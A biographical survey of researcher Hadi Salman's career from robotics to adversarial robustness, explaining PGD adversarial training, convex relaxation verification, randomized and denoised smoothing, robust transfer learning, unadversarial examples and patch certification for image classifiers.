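# Hadi Salman: from Microsoft's AI residency to Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT and OpenAI

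## Studies in Beirut and Pittsburgh, and the field he entered in 2018

Hadi Salman is a machine-learning researcher best known for his work on robustness, which is a neural network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone tampers slightly with its input. He describes himself as a research lead at OpenAI working on large language models, and LebNet (2025), a network of Lebanese technology professionals, said he leads a team there when it announced that he had joined its board. He worked first with researchers at Microsoft who wanted mathematical proofs of robustness and then with a group at MIT better known for training and testing robust models, so his papers, read in order, cover a good part of the subject's history.

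### Robotics

Salman double-majored in mathematics and mechanical engineering at the American University of Beirut from 2012 to 2016. In the summer of 2015 he worked in Howie Choset's biorobotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, as part of an eleven-week research programme for undergraduates. The Robotics Institute (2015), which runs the programme, published two of his papers in its journal of student work. In one, Salman, Tony Dear and Choset modelled the sideways skid of a snakeboard, a kind of skateboard whose two sets of wheels pivot under the rider's feet. In the other, Salman, Chaohui Gong and Choset studied a snake robot floating in space, which can turn only by changing its shape. A robot with so many joints has far too many shapes to plan over directly, so they restricted it to a family of shapes described by two numbers and looked for cycles in those numbers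 that would rotate a simulated eight-link snake about each of its axes.

He came back to Carnegie Mellon in August 2016 for a master's in robotics under Choset and Matthew Travers. Several of the papers from this period are about where a robot should go to gather information. In *Ergodic Coverage In Constrained Environments Using Stochastic Trajectory Optimization*, Ayvali, Salman and Choset (2017) studied ergodic coverage, the rule that a searching robot should spend time in each region in proportion to the chance of finding its target there. Earlier versions treated the robot's sensor as a point and ignored obstacles. Their planner draws a batch of candidate paths at random, penalises those that hit something, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from a distribution fitted to those. Roboticists still cite the method, most recently in *TRACE* (2026), a paper on robots that plan their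 own route for scanning a scene.

Salman, Ayvali and colleagues (2017) applied much the same planner to medicine in *Trajectory-Optimized Sensing for Active Search of Tissue Abnormalities in Robotic Surgery*. Their robots pressed on artificial organs to find stiff lumps, as a surgeon feels for a tumour. Earlier systems mostly searched for the single stiffest point, but this one planned its path to trace the outline of each lump as well.

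Salman's work turned to neural networks with *Learning to Sequence Robot Behaviors for Visual Navigation* (Salman, Singhal and colleagues, 2018). The team trained one network to drive a wheeled robot through a simulated maze with brick walls and another to drive it through a maze with black walls and a purple floor. A third network, the meta-policy, used the camera image to choose every few steps which of the two should steer. All three learned by trial and error, with a reward for distance covered and a penalty of 200 points for a collision. On a course that joined the two mazes, neither driving network could reach the end alone. A hand-written rule that used each network in the maze it was trained on succeeded in 40% of trials, with an average reward of 669.3, while the learned meta-policy succeeded in 80%, with an average of 988.5. The meta-policy did better because it learned to use both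 networks in the brick maze. The second network moved slowly there, turning left and right, so the meta-policy used it for the corners and the faster first network for the straights. The averages come from only ten episodes, all in simulation.

Salman, Yadollahpour and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Diffeomorphic Normalizing Flows*, moved away from robots altogether. A normalizing flow is a way of representing a complicated probability distribution: start from a simple one, such as a bell curve, and push its samples through a transformation that one can also run backwards. The difficulty is to find transformations that are flexible and still reversible. Salman and his co-authors, at the universities of Pittsburgh and Virginia, let a neural network v define a velocity at every point of space and moved each sample along it in many small steps:

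$$\phi(t+\Delta t, z) = \phi(t,z) + \Delta t \, v(\phi(t,z))$$

Following −v instead runs the flow backwards, and if the steps are small enough, the sample returns almost exactly to where it began. Because each step changes so little, a quick approximation is also enough for the determinant that measures how the flow stretches space, which is otherwise the slow part of the calculation. Salman and colleagues tested the flow inside an image model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where it scored 88.97 against 90.31 for the strongest rival (lower is better). That result depended on an extra signal from the rest of the model, which the rival also used. Without it, the flow scored 101.14. They acknowledged that another group had just proposed the same kind of flow with a more accurate way of taking the steps.

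By the time that paper appeared, in October 2018, Salman had changed fields. He had spent May to August on the prediction team at Uber ATG, Uber's self-driving division, modelling the uncertainty in forecasts of what other road users would do. He said in an interview for Microsoft's *AI Residency* page that his work between robotics and machine learning had convinced him to specialise in AI. None of his robotics papers described here deals with an adversary, but the maze experiment's meta-policy was a neural network acting on raw camera pixels, and by 2018 researchers knew that such networks had a serious weakness.

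### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed that adding a barely visible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by searching for the one that most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images.

An adversarial example, then, is an input x + δ that the model gets wrong although the perturbation δ is small. Researchers usually measure "small" with one of two norms:

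$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1, lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to eight levels. The ℓ2 norm is the total length of the change, which the attacker may spread over the picture or concentrate in a few pixels. A robustness figure means little without the norm and the size of ε, because the same ε allows different changes under each norm. For example, an image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, and shifting each of them by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

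Neither norm matches how people judge similarity. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixels greatly but leaves the subject recognisable. Researchers use the norms because they are precise enough to optimise against and to prove things about.

### Mądry's group and adversarial training

The formulation that Salman's later work builds on came from the MIT group of Aleksander Mądry, who had also come from another field. According to MIT News' *Doing machine learning the right way*, Mądry studied computer science and physics in Wrocław, wrote a prize-winning doctoral thesis on graph algorithms at MIT, and taught for three years at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne before returning to MIT in 2015. There he turned to deep learning, which seemed to work without anyone understanding why. His group began to study it through experiments, and adversarial examples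 became one of its main subjects.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole problem as a contest between two optimisers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image drawn from the data 𝒟, y for its correct label, S for the set of perturbations δ that the attacker may use (for example, all those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε), and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximization finds the attacker's worst allowed perturbation of the image, and the outer minimization chooses parameters for which even that perturbation does little damage. Adversarial training repeatedly attacks the current network on a batch of images, then updates the parameters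 to classify the attacked images correctly.

For the attack they used projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point within the limit and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y) \right)$$

The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, α sets the length of the step, and the projection Π returns the result to the allowed set if the step leaves it. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step. Training against that weaker attack fails when ε is large, because the network learns to resist only the narrow set of examples that one step produces and still has no defence against PGD.

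PGD also seemed likely to fail, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks and an attack that climbs uphill may get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. It reached many peaks, but their heights were almost the same, so they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that relies on gradients alone.

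They also found that robustness requires larger networks. A small network trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, even though it could learn to classify unperturbed images well. With enough capacity, their MNIST network correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 8, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. With ordinary training, the same wide architecture reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images, about eight points higher than with adversarial training.

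### Broken defences and the search for certificates

Many other defences of the time reported better numbers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls 2018 "a loud year for adversarial attacks and defenses", and the work that drew the most attention was probably an audit. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading venue. All nine came without proofs, and their designers had argued that they held even against an attacker who knows the network completely. Seven of them worked by spoiling the gradient that attacks like PGD follow, so the adversarial examples still existed but PGD failed to find them. Athalye and his co-authors broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

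Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in steps, it has no useful gradient for an ordinary attack to follow. Athalye and colleagues left the network's forward pass unchanged but substituted a smooth function for the encoding when computing gradients. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from the 50% that the designers had reported to zero. The designers had also reported 80% accuracy for the encoding combined with adversarial training. The new attack cut this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

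Randomness did not help much either. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and its designers dismissed an attack over all the random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradient over a sample of those choices was sufficient, and accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, dropped from 32.8% to zero. (Randomized smoothing, which Salman took up at Microsoft, also adds noise to images, but in order to prove something about the answer.)

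Adversarial training survived the audit, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was good evidence for the method, though not a proof. PGD finds a perturbation with a high loss, but safety depends on the highest possible loss, so a better attack may exist even when PGD fails.

Some researchers concluded that they should prove the absence of adversarial examples directly. A certificate for an input x is a mathematical guarantee that

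$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

where f(x) is the label that the classifier gives. No future attack within that limit can overturn it. The guarantee covers only the stated norm and size, however, and only that input. It also does not make the label correct: a network can be provably steadfast in a mistake. Researchers therefore count the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and holds a certificate for.

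Checking every δ one by one is impossible, so the early methods used relaxations. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, first posted in November 2017, presented an influential one. The perturbations within the limit produce a complicated set of possible outputs at the network's last layer. The method encloses that set in a larger, convex one, which is much easier to search. If the predicted class scores highest everywhere in the larger set, it does so everywhere in the true set, which proves that no perturbation within the limit changes the prediction. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the points where another class scores higher may lie outside the true set. The method never misses an adversarial example, but it raises false alarms, and looser enclosures produce more of them.

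Early proofs guaranteed much less robustness than networks showed against actual attacks. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained a network with a single hidden layer on MNIST and proved that no attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 could push its error above 35%. Mądry's MNIST network had an error of about 11% under attacks three times that size, but there was no proof that a cleverer attack would not do better. The difference was partly due to the networks, but loose bounds may also have contributed. In a second 2018 paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang noted that earlier relaxations were loose on any network not trained specifically to suit them, and proposed a tighter one. When Salman started at Microsoft in September 2018, it was still unclear how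 much further such bounds could be tightened.

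## Provable robustness at Microsoft Research, 2018 to 2020

Salman's first project in Microsoft's roughly year-long AI residency was to find out how tight these bounds could get. Seven months in, he told Microsoft's interviewer that his mentors were mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, and that he lived like a graduate student "but with no pressure and with way more compute resources". The project required solving millions of small linear programs, each taking a few seconds, on a cluster of about 3,000 CPUs. With jobs that short, delays in handing them out soon take up more time than the jobs themselves. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, had no scheduler fast enough, so Salman built one, which he called his favourite accomplishment so far.

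Salman's residency produced two papers on robustness in 2019, both with him as first author. Greg Yang of Microsoft co-wrote both and is named in the second as primary mentor. Pengchuan Zhang of Microsoft and Huan Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) also worked on both, while Cho-Jui Hsieh of UCLA worked only on the first. Three more Microsoft researchers joined for the second: Jerry Li, Ilya Razenshteyn and Sébastien Bubeck. Li's Microsoft Research profile lists him in the Machine Learning and Optimization Group. Bubeck had moved to Microsoft Research from Princeton in 2014, and a 2024 profile by GESDA, a Geneva science foundation, lists him as head of the Machine Learning Foundations group.

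### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, treat verification as a minimisation problem. A classifier computes a score f_i for each class i and answers with the class that scores highest. If c is its answer on the image x, the margin is

$$m = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \min_{i \ne c} \; \big[ f_c(x+\delta) - f_i(x+\delta) \big]$$

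A positive m means that no perturbation within the limit can raise another class's score above that of c. PGD gives only an upper bound on m, but certifying robustness requires a lower bound above zero.

Computing m exactly is NP-complete for the usual kind of network, so nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as networks grow. Reluplex, an exact verifier from 2017, could need several hours for one input to a network of 300 neurons. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, the function max(0, z) that such networks apply to each neuron's input z. Its graph bends at zero, which makes the problem non-convex.

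The relaxation replaces the bent line with a triangle. Suppose z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u. Instead of requiring the neuron's output a to equal max(0, z), the verifier requires only that

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

For example, if l = −1 and u = 1, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 0.5. Every constraint is now linear, so a standard solver can find the smallest margin. Because the triangles enclose every true output, that margin is a lower bound on m.

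The verifier must first find l and u for each neuron. It finds each bound by solving a linear program of the same kind on the layers before that neuron, which is where the millions of jobs came from. Errors also build up from layer to layer, because loose bounds in an early layer give the next layer larger triangles and therefore even looser bounds.

By 2019 there were many methods of this family, and they looked quite different. Some kept only one straight line below the ReLU and one above it, which let them carry bounds through the network without a solver. Others, including the convex outer polytope method of 2017, worked on the dual problem, in which the verifier assigns a penalty to violating each constraint and looks for the penalties that give the highest lower bound.

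Salman and colleagues proved that none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the triangles. The methods with two lines clearly can't, since two lines enclose the ReLU less tightly than three. For the dual of the relaxed problem, the best multipliers give exactly the relaxed minimum. The dual of the original problem, which keeps the ReLU's bend, gives the same value, although it seemed likely to be tighter. The multipliers enter the problem linearly, and a linear function has the same minimum over the bent line as over the triangle drawn around it. Better algorithms of this kind could therefore only come closer to the bound the triangles give.

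The team computed the limit exactly for a range of networks, using more than 22 CPU-years, to find out whether it was close enough to the truth to be useful. The table gives their results on the MNIST digits at ε = 0.1 for two small networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The figures are for robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or under some allowed perturbation.

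| | Trained against PGD | Trained with the 2017 polytope method |
|---|---|---|
| Error that PGD finds | 15.86% | 13.39% |
| Exact solver: at least | 16.25% | 14.45% |
| Exact solver: at most | 34.37% | 14.45% |
| Best possible relaxation: at most | 61.59% | 17.24% |
| Earlier fast relaxation: at most | 71.34% | 18.32% |

For the network trained against PGD, the best relaxation proves only that the error is at most 61.59%. The exact solver, with a time limit of an hour, had already shown that the error is at most 34.37%, so the relaxation's bound is at least 27 percentage points too high. Adversarial examples that PGD missed therefore cannot explain the gap between that bound and the error PGD found. Going from the fast method to the best possible one had lowered the bound by less than ten points.

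In a second experiment, the team looked for the largest ε at which each method could certify an image. On MNIST, PGD's estimate was 1.5 to 5 times the certified value for networks trained normally or against PGD, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times the certified value. Solving the full relaxation took so much computation that these comparisons used only ten images from each dataset.

The right-hand column of the table shows that when training has already shaped a network to suit the relaxation, the best bound is within three points of the true value. The barrier is therefore a serious obstacle to verifying a network that somebody else has trained, but a smaller one to training a network that is easy to verify. Salman and his coauthors acknowledge this and point to interval bound propagation, which gives very loose bounds but, when used in training, had produced the best verified accuracy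 of the time.

### Verification after the barrier

An appendix to the paper lists the places where the relaxation loses precision, and later researchers worked on them. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, noticed that the triangle depends only on z, the weighted sum that enters the ReLU, and ignores the separate inputs to that sum. They worked out the tightest convex shape around the neuron's output and all of its inputs together. Describing that shape can take exponentially many inequalities, but their algorithm quickly finds the one that a given solution violates most, so the verifier adds only those it needs. They tried to verify the first 1,000 MNIST test images, leaving out any that the network misclassified. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, the triangle relaxation verified 201 images and the tighter one 429. A fast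 version without a solver verified 279, in about a sixth of the time the triangle relaxation took. Attacks failed on 842 images, so many were neither verified nor successfully attacked. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, recounts how other groups relaxed several neurons jointly.

Branch and bound, the approach that has won the field's annual competition in recent years, splits the problem into cases. If a neuron's input may be negative or positive, the verifier treats the two possibilities separately. In each case the ReLU is a straight line, so the relaxation is exact for that neuron. The method gives an exact answer if it runs for long enough, but the number of cases can double with every split. α,β-CROWN, a verifier whose development Huan Zhang co-leads, limits the running time by computing fast linear bounds for many cases at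 once on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour of the network. It came first among the seven tools ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The report still calls neural network verification an open problem, and its results support this. In one benchmark, the best CIFAR-10 networks have a certified accuracy of 66.04% at an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255. The network for the 8/255 limit classifies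 only 57.19% of unperturbed images correctly. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 verification tasks with networks of this type, and it ran out of time on 2,994. Another benchmark uses two vision transformers that classify CIFAR-10 images. Each has fewer than 80,000 parameters, because transformers are hard to verify and the team that proposed these two kept them shallow and narrow.

### Randomized smoothing

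Salman's second residency paper took a different route to a certificate. Randomized smoothing places no bounds on the network's inner workings. It starts with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and builds a new one, g, that answers with the class f gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\delta)=c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

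Here σ is the strength of the noise. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved earlier in 2019 that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

changes the answer of g. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

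The proof works because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. This overlap limits how far the share of copies that f assigns to class A can fall, however f behaves. In the example, a shift of 0.64 could at worst lower that share from 90% to 50%, where the runner-up class would tie with A.

The radius grows slowly as f becomes more reliable. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 increases it to only 1.16. Doubling σ would double the radius, but only if f did equally well on much noisier images. A radius of 0.64 is modest. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it lets each value change by about three brightness levels out of 255.

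Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the verifier estimates it by running f on many noisy copies of the image. The certificate is therefore statistical. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) allowed a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying an image. But the method works with networks of any design and size, including ImageNet networks too large for the relaxation methods of the time.

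### Attacking the average

Cohen and his co-authors had trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Salman and colleagues trained theirs on noisy adversarial examples, and for that they needed an attack on g. If F(x)_y is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y, their attack looks for the nearby image x′ that maximises

$$-\log \; \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[ F(x'+\delta)_y \big]$$

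Cohen and colleagues had suggested a formula that looks almost the same, with the logarithm inside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[ -\log F(x'+\delta)_y \big]$$

The order matters. Suppose perturbation A gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 on two noisy copies, and perturbation B gives 0.3 on both. B does more harm to the smoothed classifier, because it lowers the average to 0.3 rather than 0.45. But the logarithm of 0.0001 is so extreme that the second formula gives A a score of 4.7 and B only 1.2, so an attack using it would choose A. Such an attack searches for an image that fools the base classifier despite the noise, while an attack using the first formula targets the vote that decides g's answer. Cohen and colleagues had found that attacks based on their formula did not work well.

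The attack uses PGD, with the average estimated from m noisy copies of the input. With one copy, it was weaker than an ordinary PGD attack on the base classifier, but it improved as m grew, up to about 128. Using that many copies in training would take too much compute, so the team used between one and eight, and kept the same noise for every step of an attack to stabilise it. They then trained the network on noisy copies of the resulting adversarial examples. Adversarial training does not prove robustness, but it made the base classifiers' predictions more consistent under noise, so the existing theorem gave larger certified radii.

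On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from Cohen and colleagues' 49% to 56% at an ℓ2 radius of 127/255 (about 0.5), and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it rose from 43% to 58%, and reached 62% when the team also pre-trained the network on ImageNet, or 63% when they added unlabelled images instead. These are large gains, but no single network achieves all of them. For each radius, the paper reports the best of many models trained with different settings, and the ImageNet figures come from 500 test images.

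The ImageNet gain is also little help in comparing the two formulas. The team trained those networks with m = 1, and the formulas give the same gradient when there is only one noisy copy, because there is nothing to average. The improvement must come from adversarial training on noisy images in general. The evidence for the new objective is on CIFAR-10, where training with more copies tended to give higher certified accuracy.

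An ℓ2 certificate also implies a weaker ℓ∞ one, so the results can be compared with those of relaxation methods. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, slightly above the 66.04% in the 2026 competition report, though the newer figure is a proof with no chance of error. At 8/255, the conversion requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74. The best smoothed networks certified about 25% of images at that radius, well below the 35.49% that verifiers have since reached with relaxation and branch and bound.

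### Research engineer and Denoised Smoothing

After the residency, Salman stayed on as a research engineer. His home page lists him at Microsoft until January 2021, and the Microsoft Research blog published a post by him on 22 December 2020. Mądry and three members of his group had commented on the smoothing paper, and much of what Salman published in 2020 was joint work with them.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) continued the work on certificates. Smoothing applies in principle to any classifier, but an ordinary one is not trained on heavy noise. Its predictions therefore vary across noisy copies of an image, so p_A is low and the certified radius shrinks to almost nothing. The earlier remedy was to retrain the network on noisy images, which someone who only rents access to it cannot do.

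Salman and his co-authors left the classifier f alone and placed a denoiser D in front of it, a second network that they trained to remove Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier becomes

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(D(x+\delta))=c\big)$$

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for D and f combined, with the same radius formula. The simplest way to train D is to minimise the squared difference between its output and the clean image. Another is to train D so that f gives the denoised image the same label as the clean one.

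When Salman's team could see inside the classifier, the results came close to those of Cohen and colleagues, who had trained theirs on noise from the start. The results were clearly worse when the team could only send the classifier images and read its answers, but the method still gave what the team believed was the first provable defence of online vision services. However, each certificate requires the service to classify a large number of noisy copies of an image.

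The paper named better denoisers as the main improvement left to make, and diffusion models later supplied them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength, so researchers don't have to train a separate denoiser for each σ. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2022) picks the step of the diffusion process whose noise level matches σ and starts denoising there. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that running many denoising steps is slow, and that small errors accumulate until the cleaned image differs substantially from the original. The classifier then has to label an image unlike those it was trained on, which weakens the certificate.

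## Joint work with Mądry's group, from Microsoft to MIT, 2020 to 2022

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) appeared in July, with Salman, who was still at Microsoft, and Andrew Ilyas, a PhD student at MIT, as equal first authors. Their co-authors were Mądry, MIT student Logan Engstrom and Microsoft research manager Ashish Kapoor. In December the same five and Sai Vemprala of Microsoft released *Unadversarial Examples* (2020).

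Salman began his PhD under Mądry in 2021. Judging only by the dates, the joint papers probably helped him get the place. The conference version of *Unadversarial Examples*, from late 2021, lists his affiliation as MIT, with a footnote stating that part of the work was done at Microsoft.

### Robust models as a starting point

The July paper is about transfer learning, which means training a model on a large dataset and then adapting it to a smaller task. One can adapt the model by training only a new last layer on the new task, or by continuing to train every layer, which takes more computation.

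Earlier research had found that the more accurate a network is on ImageNet, the better it transfers. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ImageNet than ordinary ones, so they could be expected to transfer worse. But Engstrom and others had found that one can roughly reconstruct an image from a robust network's internal features, though not from an ordinary network's. They suggested that robust training makes a network insensitive to small changes that people ignore, and so pushes it towards features more like those people use. Such features might be more useful on a new task.

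Salman and colleagues tested this with four network architectures. They trained each one normally and with adversarial training at several ℓ2 limits ε, then adapted the trained networks to twelve datasets. To keep the robust networks from scoring higher just because there were more of them, the team chose ε with one set of random seeds and measured accuracy with another. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best ordinary and best robust networks on four of the datasets.

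| Target dataset | Last layer only, ordinary | Last layer only, robust | All layers, ordinary | All layers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |

When only the last layer changed, the robust network was ahead on all twelve datasets, though on some by a fraction of a point. When every layer changed, it was ahead on nine, level on one and slightly behind on two. The large gains therefore come from changing only the last layer, which takes less computation. Salman acknowledges in his Microsoft Research blog post, *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, that training every layer usually works better in practice, and with that method the robust network's advantage is mostly a point or less. The gain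 in object detection was similarly small, from 52.80 to 53.87 on one standard benchmark.

The older rule that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy transfer better held among networks trained at the same ε, but it left out the effect of robustness. With one of the architectures, robust training cut ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.08% to 97.27%. The team concluded that accuracy and robustness each help transfer separately, and that robust training gives up some accuracy to gain robustness.

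The CIFAR datasets benefited much more than the others. The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other datasets. The explanation appears to be image resolution. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the team enlarged them to ImageNet size, so each original pixel became a block of many. A difference between two classes then covers many pixels and has a large ℓ2 norm, so a network that is insensitive to small changes can still detect it. In sharper images, the detail that separates one aircraft from another may be too small for a very robust network to detect. When the team shrank the images in every dataset to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, the datasets responded to ε much more similarly, which supports this explanation. Why robust features transfer well in the first place remained an open question.

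### Unadversarial examples

An attacker searches for the perturbation that raises a network's loss the most. In their December paper, Salman and colleagues kept the search and reversed its direction:

$$\delta_{\text{unadv}} = \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The symbols are the same as in adversarial training, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. The resulting pattern raises the network's confidence in the correct answer.

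This is useful because people who run vision systems often control the object but not the picture. The operator of a delivery drone, for example, can repaint the landing pad but can't choose the weather or the angle of approach. Someone who controlled every pixel wouldn't need to do this, since they could write the answer into the image.

To make a sticker for the class "tiger", the algorithm starts from random colours and pastes the sticker onto a photograph of a tiger at a random position, size and angle. It then adjusts the sticker's pixels to lower the network's loss, leaving the network unchanged, and repeats this with photographs of other tigers. For a three-dimensional object, the algorithm designs the whole surface in a similar way, by rendering the object against random backgrounds. A renderer does not supply the gradients the algorithm needs, so the team approximated them by tracking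 where each point of the surface appears in the picture and ignoring effects such as lighting.

The team tried the stickers on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of digital damage, including blur, noise and artificial fog. A sticker covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the team had trained neither the network nor the sticker on these kinds of damage.

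The network still uses the object as well as the sticker. For the conference version, Salman and colleagues put stickers for the wrong class on CIFAR-10 images, and the network predicted the object's class 60.3% of the time and the sticker's class 31.2% of the time. Patches made for attacks have a much stronger effect, because attackers optimise them to work on pictures of anything, whereas the algorithm here optimised each sticker only on pictures of its own class.

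The next tests used AirSim, a Microsoft flight and driving simulator. According to Salman's second post, *Unadversarial examples* (Microsoft Research), a simulated drone landed correctly in fog every time on the optimised pad and 60% of the time on an ordinary one. In denser fog, it landed correctly more than 70% of the time on the optimised pad and never on the ordinary one. Optimised surfaces also made a jet, a bus and a lorry easier to recognise in bad weather. For a container ship, the ordinary surface did slightly better in light fog and dust, and the optimised one did better only in worse conditions.

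Finally, the team printed stickers on an inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object in 18 poses, with and without its sticker. The stickers raised a classifier's accuracy from 22% to 83% on a toy racing car, from 67% to 83% on a toy plane, from 39% to 56% on a coffee pot and from 22% to 44% on an eggnog container. The blog post gives somewhat different figures for the car and the plane, and 18 poses is a small sample, but the stickers helped with all four objects. The method needs gradients from the network that will do the recognising, or from a close substitute. A road authority that wanted to make its signs easier for carmakers' networks to recognise might not have either.

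### A vote among strips

At MIT, Salman returned to certified defenses with *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021), which protects classifiers against adversarial patches. The attacker can change pixels by any amount, but only inside one small square. Salman shared first authorship with Saachi Jain and Eric Wong, a co-author of the 2017 convex outer polytope method, and Mądry was the fourth author.

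The defence builds on derandomized smoothing, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020. Like randomized smoothing, it takes a vote over many altered copies of the image, but each copy has everything except one vertical strip blacked out, instead of having noise added. The strip can start at any column and wraps round at the edge, so an image w pixels wide has w strips. A base classifier labels each strip, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

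A sticker can influence only the strips that it touches. If the strips are b pixels wide and the sticker is m pixels wide, it touches at most

$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

of them. Let n_c be the number of votes for class c. At worst, the attacker moves all Δ votes from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by 2Δ. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same if

$$n_c > \max_{c' \ne c} n_{c'} + 2\Delta$$

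In an image 224 pixels wide, a 32-pixel square sticker covers 2% of the image. If the strips are 19 pixels wide, the sticker touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 of the 224 strips, so any lead of more than 100 votes is safe. If "dog" has 140 votes and "cat" has 30, the worst possible sticker leaves "dog" ahead by 90 to 80. If the vote is 130 to 40, the same sticker could change it to 80 to 90, so there is no certificate. The procedure uses no randomness, so its guarantee doesn't have the small chance of error that comes with randomized smoothing.

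The base classifier has the difficult task of recognising a dog from a twelfth of the picture. Levine and Feizi had used a ResNet, a common kind of convolutional network. It slides small filters over a complete rectangle of pixels, so it processes the black area as if it were part of the scene. It also needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image.

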